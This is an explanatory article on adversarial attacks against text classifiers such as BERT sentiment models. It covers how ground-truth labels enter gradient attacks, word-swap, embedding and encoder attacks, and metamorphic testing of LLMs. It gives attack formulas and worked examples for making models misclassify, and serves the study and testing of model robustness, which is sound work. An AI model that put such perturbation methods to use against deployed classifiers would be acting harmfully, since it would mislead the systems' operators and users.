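# Adversarial attacks that need no labels: why they matter, especially for text, and how they compare with attacks that need them

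## What is a label in an adversarial attack, and where is it used?

An adversarial attack is a search for inputs on which a machine-learning model, called the target model, fails. An adversarial example is an input made or chosen so that the target model gets it wrong although a person would not. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea back to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to construct adversarial examples for neural networks and simpler models. For images, the changes could be too small for the eye to notice.

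You can only tell that a model got something wrong if you know the right answer. In many attacks, that answer is a label that a person attached to the input beforehand. Other attacks use only the model's own outputs and look for cases where those outputs change or contradict one another. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart, partly because the literature uses "label" for several different things.

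### A film-review classifier

The running example is a sentiment classifier for film reviews. It takes a sentence or two from a review and returns "positive" or "negative", with a probability for each. It should classify "Highly watchable stuff" as positive. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) attacked a classifier of this kind, built on the language model BERT, and found that replacing "highly" with "exceedingly" changed its answer to negative, even though the swap would not make a reader think worse of the film.

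*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the open-source Python library TextAttack, reports a test on a classifier trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The test used DeepWordBug, an attack that makes small spelling changes. Out of 200 reviews, the classifier got 43 wrong before any changes were made. On the remaining 157, the attack succeeded 128 times and failed 29 times.

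An attacker's method depends on their access to the system. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attackers sit in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters. The level of access doesn't determine whether the attacker knows the right answers. For example, an engineer with white-box access may have a million reviews that nobody has labelled, and someone who can only paste reviews into a web form may have a labelled test set.

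### Four things called a label

The ground-truth label is the correct answer for an input, supplied by a person or another trusted source. A review's label might come from a paid annotator or from the reviewer's own star rating. In the Yelp data that Maheshwary and colleagues used, one or two stars count as negative and four or five as positive.

The predicted label is the class the classifier assigns to the review. Anyone who can run or query the classifier can get this label without reading the review.

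In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the target model's top predicted label, such as "positive", without its probability. In a soft-label or score-based attack, the attacker also sees the probabilities. This makes the attack easier, because a drop in the label's probability shows that a change to the input is working well before the predicted label changes.

"Clean-label" is a term from data poisoning, a different kind of attack in which the attacker plants bad examples in the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. NIST uses it for poisoning attacks in which the planted examples still have labels, but someone other than the attacker chooses them.

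Hard-label attacks cause the most confusion here, because readers can't tell from the name whether they use ground-truth labels. LBA, a recent hard-label attack on text (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), swaps words for synonyms and reads only the target's top answer. Yet its published algorithm also takes the ground-truth label as an input, and accepts an altered review as adversarial when the target's answer differs from that label. Guo and colleagues assume that the target classified the original review correctly, so the target's first predicted label is the same as the ground-truth label and could replace it without changing the algorithm. The ground truth is needed earlier, to choose which reviews to attack.

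### Where the correct answer enters

An attack can use ground-truth labels to choose inputs, guide the search, and judge the result.

TextAttack first uses labels to choose which reviews to attack. It skips those the classifier already gets wrong, since they need no attack to produce an error. A tester without labels cannot tell the 43 reviews the classifier gets wrong from the 157 it gets right, and has to attack all 200. Because there are only two possible answers, flipping a wrong one makes it right. If the attack flipped the same share of the 43 as it did of the 157, the tester would have 163 flips, but in about 35 of them the classifier would be wrong on the original review and right on the altered one (assuming the spelling changes left the meaning alone).

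The literature may already contain a case like this. Maheshwary and colleagues list the review "It's weird, wonderful, and not necessarily for kids" and report that replacing "necessarily" with "definitely" changed the prediction from negative to positive. Most readers would take the original as praise, so unless the table shows the two predictions in the wrong order, the attack corrected the model's error.

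The search itself is where the label appears in the mathematics. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here x is the original input as a list of numbers. For an image, these are pixel values; for a review, they are the numbers the network uses to represent each word. The ground-truth label is y. J is the loss function from the model's training, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Goodfellow and colleagues also include the model's parameters, θ, in J, but these stay fixed during the attack. The gradient ∇J, taken with respect to x, measures how fast the loss rises as each number in x rises. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative,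 and 0 if it is zero. The small number ε sets the step size, so no entry of x changes by more than ε. The altered input is x′.

A toy version of the review classifier shows what y contributes. It scores a review on three features with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and classifies the review as positive when the total is above zero. Suppose a review scores 0.30 and its ground-truth label is positive. Because the loss rises as the score falls, with ε = 0.1 the method lowers the first feature by 0.1, raises the second by 0.1 and lowers the third by 0.1. The score drops by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, to −0.05, and the classification becomes negative. If the label were negative, the method would reverse all three changes and the score would rise to 0.65. In a task with two classes, the attack therefore uses the label only to determine whether to raise or lower the score.

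With only three features, the effect is modest. In a linear model with n features and weights of average size m, the score changes by ε·m·n, which grows with n even though no feature changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. On images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

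Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, describe the iterated form, which takes many small steps:

x′₀ = x, and then x′ₖ₊₁ = Clip{ x′ₖ + α · sign(∇J(x′ₖ, y)) }

The counter k numbers the steps, and α is the size of each one. Clip keeps every entry within ε of its original value. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step on a scale from 0 to 255, and used 20 steps for ε = 16. The attacker recomputes the gradient at every step, using y each time. The formula works equally well if y is the model's own prediction instead of the true label, and Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the prediction.

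Neither formula produces a review directly, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "highly" to "exceedingly". Many attacks on text instead swap whole words or characters and check how the model's output changes. They still need a way to guide the search, such as measuring how much each swap lowers the probability of the answer they are trying to change. That answer can again be either the true label or the predicted one.

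A label can also be used to judge whether an attack succeeded. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts definitions of success by what they compare the new prediction with. Here, h is the model's prediction and c is the correct answer.

| Test | The attack succeeds if | For the altered review "Exceedingly watchable stuff" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | The new answer differs from the classifier's old answer |
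| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The new answer differs from the label of the original review |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The new answer differs from the correct label of the altered review |

Only the prediction-change test needs no ground truth. The error-region test comes closest to what people mean by a mistake, and Diochnos and colleagues argue for it as the default. But *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually can't measure it, because nobody has labelled the altered input. So they give the altered input the original's label. Goodfellow and colleagues refer to a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" when describing the use of adversarial examples in training.

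All three tests agree under two conditions, which Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness and truth proximity. Initial correctness means that the model was right about the original input. Truth proximity means that the alteration didn't change the correct answer. When both hold, the model's prediction on the original matches the ground-truth label, so using the label instead wouldn't change the result. The corrupted-instance test doesn't need initial correctness, but it still relies on truth proximity.

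For reviews, truth proximity is the doubtful assumption. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to classify reviews altered by five different attacks, with 50 reviews per attack on each dataset. On short film reviews, the volunteers gave the original label only 62.8% to 70.4% of the time, depending on the attack. Ordinary disagreement about short, ironic sentences probably explains some of the mismatches, but hardly all of them. The language model GPT-4o matched the label on 91.5% of the unaltered reviews.

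A text's ground-truth label seems much less likely to still fit after an attack changes many of its words. Maheshwary and colleagues had their own evaluators judge long reviews from the film site IMDB that their attack had altered, and 96% kept their original label. When Guo and colleagues ran the same attack with a cap of 700 queries per review, it replaced about 20% of the words, compared with about 3% in the original experiments, and their volunteers agreed with the original label 64.4% of the time.

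### Labels as a test oracle

Software testers met this difficulty long before anyone attacked a neural network. In 1981 William Howden gave the name "test oracle" to any external mechanism a tester uses to check output for correctness, such as a table of known values, a hand calculation or a written specification (quoted on the software-testing site DevelopSense). *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. If no automatic method can do this, a person has to check the output.

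In machine learning, the labels in the data usually serve as the oracle, which determines whether an output is correct. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, observes that companies often pay outside firms to produce labels by hand, which can be expensive. An attack that doesn't use labels needs another oracle to determine which of its thousands of altered reviews make the model fail. It can compare the model's prediction on an altered review with its prediction on the original, or with a second model's prediction on the same input, which testers call differential testing. It can also use a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the correct answers to related inputs must be related.

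These substitutes provide less information than a label. If the classifier classifies "Highly watchable stuff" as positive and "Exceedingly watchable stuff" as negative, and the two mean the same thing, then one of its answers is wrong, but the flip alone doesn't show which one.

### Label-free by degrees

A label-free attack, in the strict sense, uses no ground-truth labels to choose inputs, search for failures or flag them. An attack that uses labels for any of these steps is label-dependent. Many published attacks use labels for only some of the steps.

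| Attack | Ground truth to choose inputs? | To steer the search? | To judge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (Goodfellow and colleagues) | No, they ran it on a whole test set | Yes | Yes |
| Least-likely-class attack (Kurakin and colleagues) | Yes | No, it steers towards the answer the model rates least likely | Yes |
| LBA (Guo and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, though the prediction would do | Yes, though the prediction would do |
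| Genetic word-swapping attack (Maheshwary and colleagues) | No | No | No for flagging, yes for the published scores |
| Target-agnostic attack (Chauhan and colleagues) | No, they drew a random sample | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction-change search on unlabelled reviews | No | No | No |

Maheshwary and colleagues' attack is a borderline case because it needs labels only for evaluation. It swaps synonyms into a review at random until the model's prediction changes, then restores or improves words to bring the meaning closer to the original, keeping only versions for which the prediction stays changed. None of these steps requires the correct answer, so the attack could also alter unlabelled reviews. The researchers used labels to measure accuracy, which for BERT on short film reviews fell from 86% to 7.4% under the attack.

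The target-agnostic attack, by contrast, is built without the target's predictions but still depends on true labels. *Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models* (Chauhan, Bhukar and Kaul, 2021) describes a method that generates up to 20 altered versions of each sentence without querying the target. To decide which words to replace, it uses a separate network trained on ground-truth labels, with fewer than 10,000 examples per dataset. An attack counts as successful when the target's answer differs from the true label. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the altered sentences cut BERT's accuracy from 82.7% to about 61.6% on average.

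## How does a gradient attack work without the true label, and does it lose strength?

An attacker with unlabelled reviews needs a substitute for y, the true label in the fast gradient sign method. They can use the model's own prediction, or aim for the answer with the lowest predicted probability. They can also replace the loss with a measure of how far the model's output probabilities move when the input changes. If the target has no fixed set of answers, they can measure how far the network's internal values move instead.

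### The predicted label

Write ŷ for the model's prediction on the original input. The attack becomes:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, ŷ))

If the model classified x correctly, then ŷ = y, so the altered input is identical to the one computed with the true label. The same holds for the iterated attack, provided the attacker records ŷ at the start and keeps using it. If they recomputed ŷ at every step, the attack would reverse direction as soon as the prediction flipped.

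The two attacks therefore differ only on inputs that the model already gets wrong. On those inputs, the true-label attack makes the model more confident in its wrong answer, while the predicted-label attack pushes the model away from that answer and may correct the error.

This limits how much the substitution can matter. BERT classified 86% of short film reviews correctly in Maheshwary and colleagues' tests, so the two attacks could differ on at most 14 of every 100 reviews in that data. I expect an even smaller difference with hundreds of classes, because a step away from one wrong answer usually leads to another.

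### The least likely class

Kurakin and colleagues also tested an attack that heads for a particular wrong answer. It takes y_LL, the class with the lowest predicted probability, and lowers the loss for that class, so the plus sign becomes a minus:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, y_LL))

For a film-review classifier with two classes, targeting the least likely class is the same as attacking the predicted class, because the least likely class is the one the model didn't predict. If the model predicts "positive", raising the loss for "positive" and lowering the loss for "negative" both push the score for "positive" down, and the sign function removes any difference in the size of the gradients.

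When there are many classes, the true-label and least-likely-class attacks can differ in strength. Kurakin and colleagues tested both on Inception v3, a network that sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. With a single step, the attacks were about equally strong. The true-label attack produced error rates of 63% to 69% across a range of perturbation sizes, and the least-likely-class attack produced 70.5% at ε = 16. With repeated steps, one attack was much stronger than the other. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, ran the same two iterated attacks on handwritten digits and found a different order of strength.

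| Network under attack | Accuracy, iterated true-label attack | Accuracy, iterated least-likely-class attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary training, ε = 2 (Kurakin and colleagues) | 31.4% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training, ε = 16 (Kurakin and colleagues) | 25.9% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training, ε = 16 (Kurakin and colleagues) | 23.2% | 1.5% |
| Digits, ordinary training (Na and colleagues) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
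| Digits, adversarial training (Na and colleagues) | 60.2% | 89.0% |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The second row is the most striking: the network got almost no answers right under the attack that didn't use the true label, but about a quarter right under the attack that did.

The choice of target may explain the gap. The experiment added a target at the same time as it removed the true label, so the gap shouldn't be credited to the missing label. A fixed target makes every step aim for the same class, whereas the true-label attack only has to move away from the right answer, and the steepest direction for doing so can change from one step to the next. Knowing the true label would almost never change the attacker's choice of target, since the class that a decent network rates lowest out of 1,000 is hardly ever the correct one.

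The advantage also depends on the size of the change and on how accuracy is measured. At ε = 2, the true-label attack was stronger when a network got credit for having the right class among its five most likely answers. Accuracy was 43.1% under that attack and 49.3% under the one without the true label.

The last row, from Na and colleagues, reverses the order by a wide margin. Their network was trained on images from the one-step least-likely-class attack, but that alone may not explain the reversal, because Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network had similar training and its accuracy still fell to 1.5%. The number of classes or the simplicity of the images could also matter. These results are old and cover few networks, so they don't support a general ranking of the two attacks.

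The least-likely-class attack also transferred less well between networks than the iterated true-label attack. Kurakin and colleagues took images that had fooled one copy of Inception v3 at ε = 16 and showed them to a second copy, trained from a different random start. The iterated true-label images fooled the second copy 46% of the time, and the least-likely-class images 13%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks fit one network's parameters too closely. The weaker transfer would matter more than the 0.7% to an attacker who can't compute gradients on the real target.

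### When the true label makes a test weaker

Using the true label clearly does harm in one situation. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on images from the one-step true-label attack and then tested it with the same attack. The attack raised the network's accuracy from 76.6% on unaltered images to 88.7% on attacked images at ε = 8.

They called the effect label leaking. A label has leaked for an image if the network classifies the attacked version correctly when the attacker used the true label to make it, but wrongly when the attacker didn't. They attribute this to the single step being a simple, predictable change that the network can learn to recognise.

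The three-feature toy classifier shows how this could work. An attack that uses the true label shifts the features of every positive review in the same pattern, and those of every negative review in the reverse pattern. A network that trains on these reviews can learn to use the shift as a clue to the label. If the attack uses the model's prediction instead, the shift reveals only that prediction.

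When Kurakin and colleagues both trained and tested with the one-step least-likely-class attack, accuracy was again lower on attacked images (72.0% to 73.4%) than on unaltered ones (77.3%). The effect also disappeared with iterated attacks, whose changes are more varied. On an older digit classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues, they found at most 79 leaked labels in 10,000 test images. That was too few to push accuracy above its normal level, which is probably why nobody had noticed the effect before.

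Na and colleagues trained a network on least-likely-class images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, without using true labels to make the attacked images. The network still scored higher under the one-step true-label attack at ε = 16 (95.2%) than on unaltered images (92.3%). They offer a different explanation, which is that after this kind of training, the gradient can reverse a short distance from the original image, so a long step in the original direction starts to lower the loss. If they are right, avoiding true labels during training doesn't guarantee a trustworthy test, and it is safer not to rely on a single-step attack.

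Kurakin and colleagues prefer the model's prediction to the true label in one-step tests because of label leaking. They also mention the alternative of comparing the model's whole probability distribution before and after the change.

### Divergence between outputs

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) develops this alternative in full. The method was designed to train better classifiers, but its central search is a label-free attack. The paper calls the change this search finds the virtual adversarial perturbation, because the model's current probabilities serve as a "virtual" label.

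The search needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(k) · log( p(k) / q(k) )

The sum runs over the possible answers k, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, so KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) usually differ.

Let r be the change to the input x, and let D(r) be the KL divergence between the model's output on x and its output on x + r. The attacker wants the r of length at most ε that maximizes D(r). Length here is Euclidean, so ε limits the square root of the sum of r's squared entries rather than each entry separately.

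The gradient of D at r = 0 is always zero, so an attack can't start by stepping along it. When r = 0, the two outputs are identical and D = 0. Since D is never negative, this is its lowest point, where a smooth function has zero gradient.

A small classifier makes this concrete. It represents a review by two numbers, with weights 2 and 1, and adds them up into a score called a logit. It then converts the logit z into a probability of "positive" with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose that a review has a logit of 1, which gives p = 0.731. If q is the probability after the change, the gradient of the divergence works out as:

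∇D(r) = (q − p) · (2, 1)

At r = 0 we have q = p, so the gradient is zero. The predicted-label attack avoids this problem by rounding p up to 1 in the formula, so its gradient is (0.731 − 1) · (2, 1), or about (−0.54, −0.27).

Since the slope is zero, Miyato and colleagues turn to the curvature. The second-order Taylor approximation of D around r = 0 is:

D(r) ≈ D(0) + ∇D(0)·r + ½ rᵀHr = ½ rᵀHr

The first two terms vanish. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0, which measures how sharply D curves upwards in each direction. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. Among all changes of length ε, the one that makes rᵀHr largest points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and the divergence is then about ½ε²λ₁.

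In the example, H is p(1 − p) = 0.197 times the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). The leading eigenvector of H is (0.894, 0.447), which is the weights (2, 1) scaled to length 1, and its eigenvalue λ₁ is 0.983. The logit doesn't change along the perpendicular direction (1, −2). With a step length of 0.5, the attacker can go either way along the leading eigenvector.

| Change r | New logit | New probability of "positive" | Second-order estimate of D | Full KL divergence |
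|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.447, −0.224) | −0.118 | 0.47 | 0.123 | 0.140 |
| (0.447, 0.224) | 2.118 | 0.89 | 0.123 | 0.101 |

The first change flips the answer, while the second makes the classifier more confident in the answer it already gave. The second-order form is the same for both, because reversing the sign of r leaves rᵀHr unchanged. The full divergence is larger for the change that flips the answer.

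### Finding the direction cheaply

For a real input, H is far too big to work with directly. Finding its eigenvectors takes time that grows with the cube of the number of input entries. Miyato and colleagues avoid this with a standard technique called power iteration:

1. Pick a random direction d of length 1.
2. Multiply it by H, which stretches the part of d that lies along the leading eigenvector more than any other part.
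3. Rescale the result to length 1 and repeat.

They approximate Hd without computing H. For a very small number ξ (they used one millionth), Hd is approximately the change in the gradient between r = 0 and r = ξd, divided by ξ. The gradient at r = 0 is zero, so they need only the gradient at r = ξd, which takes one backward pass. The final change to the input is r = εd.

In the example, starting from d = (1, 0) gives Hd = 0.197 × (4, 2), which rescales to (0.894, 0.447). One round is enough to find the direction, both here and for any smooth classifier with two classes, however many layers it has, because its Hessian at r = 0 has curvature only along the gradient of the logit. The predicted-label attack follows the same line if it also measures length as the square root of the sum of squares.

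For a film-review classifier, the elaborate method finds the same direction as the simple one, except that the sign may be reversed. Starting from (−1, 0) leads to (−0.894, −0.447), and a random start is equally likely to produce either sign, so half the time the attack would make the classifier more confident. An attacker can fix this by running the model on both x + r and x − r and keeping whichever gives the larger full divergence. In a two-answer model with a linear score, that is always the one that moves the score towards the other answer.

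With more classes, the leading eigenvector depends on all the probabilities, and one round may not find it exactly. Miyato and colleagues tried one, two and four rounds when training on CIFAR-10 and got error rates of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25%, so the extra rounds made no useful difference there. They warn that this depends on one eigenvalue being much larger than the rest, which isn't guaranteed for other data or models.

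A large divergence also shows a mistake only if the correct answer stayed the same, which for images normally means keeping ε small. Miyato and colleagues describe the altered CIFAR-10 images as "on the verge of total corruption" at the setting that worked best for training. A changed answer on such an image may be reasonable.

### From word embeddings back to words

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, apply the same search to text. They can't add a small change to a word, so they add it to the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. If s is the whole review as one long list of embeddings and d is a small random vector, the change is:

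r = ε · g / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of KL( p(·|s) ‖ p(·|s + d) ) with respect to s + d

This is one round of power iteration, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. They also rescale the embeddings to a standard size, because otherwise a network could learn embeddings so large that a change of length ε would be trivial.

The gradient matters here because random changes are inefficient. Reviews in the IMDB data average 239 words, and each word is represented by 256 numbers, so an average review has about 61,000 numbers. In a space that large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so typically only about 1/250 of a random change's length lies along the gradient.

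However, the result doesn't correspond to any text that someone could type into a review form. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge this. They present the method only as a way to stabilise a classifier during training and don't claim that it defends against an attacker.

Rounding each altered embedding to the nearest real word doesn't make the attack work. On IMDB they report that ε = 5 works well. Spread evenly over 239 words, that moves each word by about 0.32, while a typical rescaled embedding has a length of about 16, so the nearest word would almost always be the original. Larger changes could substitute a word with a different meaning. In their network without adversarial training, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", because the two words appear in similar sentences. An attack that swapped one for the other would flip the prediction, but the new prediction would be correct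 because the review's meaning would have changed too.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, make the changes easier to translate into words by allowing movement only towards words that exist. For each word in the review they find a small set of nearest neighbours, for instance ten, and draw an arrow of length 1 from the word to each of them. The change to the word is a weighted sum of these arrows:

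r = Σ αₖ dₖ

Here dₖ is the arrow towards neighbour k and αₖ is its weight. The gradient now determines the weights, and a large weight marks a replacement that should have a strong effect on the output. One version uses the true label, while another, iVAT-Text, uses the KL divergence and needs no label.

Suppose the two-number classifier above reads the word "highly", the arrow to "exceedingly" is (−0.6, 0.8), and the arrow to "barely" is (−0.8, −0.6). Moving one unit along the first arrow lowers the logit by 0.4, and moving one unit along the second lowers it by 2.2, so the method would put most of the weight on "barely". But "Barely watchable stuff" really is a negative review. The gradient can be used to find words that change the output, but it contains no information about whether they also change the meaning.

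Even when the attack moves an embedding toward other words, the result is a blend that stops well short of any single word. To get a readable review, the attacker has to choose a replacement word, swap it in and run the classifier again, since the effect of a small movement may not carry over to a large one. In *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, Barham and Feizi (2019) further improve readability by projecting each change onto the directions of nearby words and discarding any change below a threshold, so that only a few words in a sequence move.

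### Distance inside an encoder

Some models give no answer that an attacker could compare. An encoder, for example, turns an input into a list of numbers, called a representation, for other systems to use. Developers often download a public encoder and train a small private classifier on top of it. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) adapts gradient attacks to image encoders by replacing the loss with a distance between representations.

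Their one-step attack, U-FGSM, comes in two forms. Let f be the encoder and d a distance between representations:

Untargeted: x′ = clip( x + α · sign(∇d( f(x), f(x + η) )) )

Targeted: x′ = clip( x − α · sign(∇d( f(x), f(t) )) )

Here α is the step size, and clip keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The untargeted form moves the representation away from where it started. It needs η, a tiny extra change, because the distance from a point to itself is zero, and so is its gradient. The targeted form moves the representation towards that of another image, t, so it doesn't have this problem. U-PGD, the iterated version, starts from a random point within ε of the original and takes many small steps, returning to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it.

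Without classes, it isn't obvious how far a representation has to move for an attack to count as successful. Petrov and Kwiatkowska use two measures, both based on comparisons with other images.

Breakaway risk is the probability that the worst change of size ε to an image moves its representation closer to that of a different, randomly chosen image than to that of the original. If x is the original image, x′ the attacked version and z the other image, this is the probability that d( f(x′), f(z) ) < d( f(x′), f(x) ).

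For overlap risk, the attacker alters both images in a pair, pushing x towards z and z towards x. The two overlap if the attacked z ends up closer to the original x than the attacked x does. The encoder can then confuse the two images.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska took both measurements on the last internal layer of ResNet50, an ordinary image classifier, and on six encoders trained without labels. The last column below shows how far five untargeted U-PGD steps moved a typical image at ε = 0.05. A value of 98.70% means the attacked image was further from its original than 98.70% of random pairs of images are from each other.

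| Encoder | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Movement after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (trained with labels) | 0.120% | 92.48% | 98.70% |
| SimCLR | 0.039% | 45.61% | 43.65% |
| PixPro | 0.190% | 39.65% | 14.35% |
| AMDIM | 0.414% | 34.30% | 81.30% |
| MOCOv2 | 0.254% | 91.80% | 65.10% |

After 50 steps, the last column is 99.90% for every encoder, so the differences at five steps reflect only how quickly each encoder fails. The ranking also depends on the measure. AMDIM has the lowest overlap risk but the highest breakaway risk, and Petrov and Kwiatkowska conclude that no encoder is the most robust overall.

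The breakaway risks are small, but each is based on comparing the attacked image with only one other image at a time. A risk of 0.039% means that about one image in 2,600 is closer to the attacked image than the original is, and a large collection will nearly always contain such an image. Petrov and Kwiatkowska found that the original was still the nearest image in the dataset for at most 0.1% of attacked images, whichever encoder they used.

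An attack can move a representation a long way without changing any answer. If the two-number classifier sat on top of an encoder, an attack could push the representation any distance along (1, −2) and the logit would stay at 1. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore describe robustness of the representation as a stronger requirement than robust classification.

To see whether the movements matter in practice, they tested an impersonation attack on photographs of cats and dogs. The attacker could compute gradients through MOCOv2 but had no access to the classifier built on it. The attack used targeted U-PGD to give a cat the representation of a dog, or the reverse, and fooled the classifier in 34.20% of cases after three steps, 62.78% after ten and 76.43% after 50. The search used no labels, but pairing each cat with a dog required knowing which was which. The results include no true-label attack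 on the same classifier, so they don't show how much weaker, if at all, the attack is without labels.

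## How can relations between a text model's answers replace labels?

A tester can find errors in text without gradients by using metamorphic relations, which are rules for how the correct answers to related inputs should relate to each other. This method, called metamorphic testing, works on any model that returns an answer. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, credits it to T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, who proposed it in 1998, and reports that Meta, NASA and Google have used it.

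### A relation as a test oracle

You may not know the square of 3,917, but you know that −3,917 has the same square. If a program gives different results for the two numbers, at least one result is wrong.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an input relation Rᵢ that implies an output relation Rₒ. With h again standing for the model's prediction:

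Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(h(x₁), …, h(xₙ)), where n ≥ 2

In a paraphrase test on film reviews, n is 2, Rᵢ is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁", and Rₒ is h(x₁) = h(x₂). A violation occurs when Rᵢ is true and Rₒ is false. If the supposed paraphrase changed the meaning, Rᵢ is false and we can't conclude anything from the test.

As with the squares, a violation means that at least one of the answers is wrong, and nobody has to supply the correct one.

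A single test on an unlabelled review has four steps:

1. Take a source input, such as "Highly watchable stuff".
2. Change it in a way that satisfies the input relation. Here the follow-up input is "Exceedingly watchable stuff".
3. Run the classifier on both. Suppose it answers "positive" and then "negative".
4. Compare the answers. They should match, so the tester records a violation.

Cho and colleagues built LLMorph, a tool that automates these steps for large language models. In an example from *LLMORPH* (2026), the tool takes a short passage and question about glaciers, adds random spaces to the text, sends both versions to GPT-4o and compares the answers. Both queries use the same task instruction, because changing the instruction could also change the answer.

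In one test of GPT-4, Cho and colleagues asked whether a statement followed from a given text. The model answered "neutral" for the original and "entailment", meaning that the statement followed, for a paraphrase. "Neutral" was correct, because the text didn't establish that the man it described was performing. The tool flagged the pair without having the correct answer.

Comparing two answers is easy when the model chooses from a fixed list, but free text needs a measure of similarity. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score how close two answers were in meaning. They set a threshold of 0.8 for relations that require the same answer and 0.4 for relations that require a different one. They chose these thresholds by inspecting a preliminary set of answer pairs by hand, so setting up the test still took some human judgement, even though nobody labelled the source inputs.

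Comparing translations crudely can miss errors and raise false alarms. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (Xie, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes two English sentences that differed only in the words "treasure" and "interior". The Chinese translation of "taking down listing" changed from "removed from shelves" to "delete list", but a method that compared overall sentence structure missed the error. Methods that compare words have trouble with synonyms, which caused 72.5% of one such method's false alarms and 88.2% of another's on Google's English-to-Chinese translations. Xie and colleagues instead matched corresponding fragments of the two translations and compared their meanings. This raised the F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are right with the share of errors found, by an average of 29.9%.

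### Same, different, higher or logically consistent

Invariance relations require the model's answer to stay the same. Paraphrasing a review, or adding a typo that leaves it readable, shouldn't change the predicted sentiment. The strictness of the relation depends on the type of output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", after which the label should still be "positive". If the model returns a score instead, the second sentence could reasonably get a higher one.

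A classifier that labels every review positive will pass every invariance test. Relations that require different answers can catch this failure. "This is a good film" and "This is not a good film" should get different labels, so if the classifier gives them the same one, one of its two answers is wrong.

A directional relation limits the direction in which the output may change. For example, adding a sentence of praise to a review must not lower its sentiment score. To check this, the tester needs the model's scores, or at least ratings on a scale with several steps, because the score often changes while the top label stays the same.

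A model's answers to related questions should be logically consistent. For example, if a model that detects duplicate questions classifies question A as a duplicate of question B, symmetry requires the same answer when the order is reversed. Transitivity requires that if A duplicates B and A duplicates C, then B duplicates C. The tester can check both rules using only the model's own answers, without rewriting any question and risking a change in its meaning. However, transitivity assumes a strict definition of "duplicate". If near matches count, B and C can each be close enough to A but too different from each other to be duplicates.

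Sometimes the follow-up input depends on the first answer. If a model answers "the Seine" when asked which river runs through Paris, the tester can ask whether the Seine runs through Paris and expect a yes. Cho and colleagues' definition doesn't cover this case because its input relation involves only inputs, but Zheng and colleagues use a broader definition that covers it.

To find out which relations researchers had used on language, Cho and colleagues screened 1,024 papers published up to June 2024. They found 44 that stated their relations explicitly, none from before 2018, and extracted 191 relations covering 24 language tasks. Here are some of them:

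| Kind | Task | Change or condition | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Question answering | Misspell a word | Same answer |
| Invariance | Translation | Translate into another language and back | Same proper nouns |
| Difference | Sentiment analysis | Add a negation | Different sentiment |
| Direction | Sentiment analysis | Change a full stop to an exclamation mark | Stronger sentiment |
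| Logic | Relation extraction | Swap two entities whose relation is asymmetrical | Opposite relation |
| Logic | Natural language inference | x₁ implies x₂, and x₂ implies x₃ | x₁ does not contradict x₃ |

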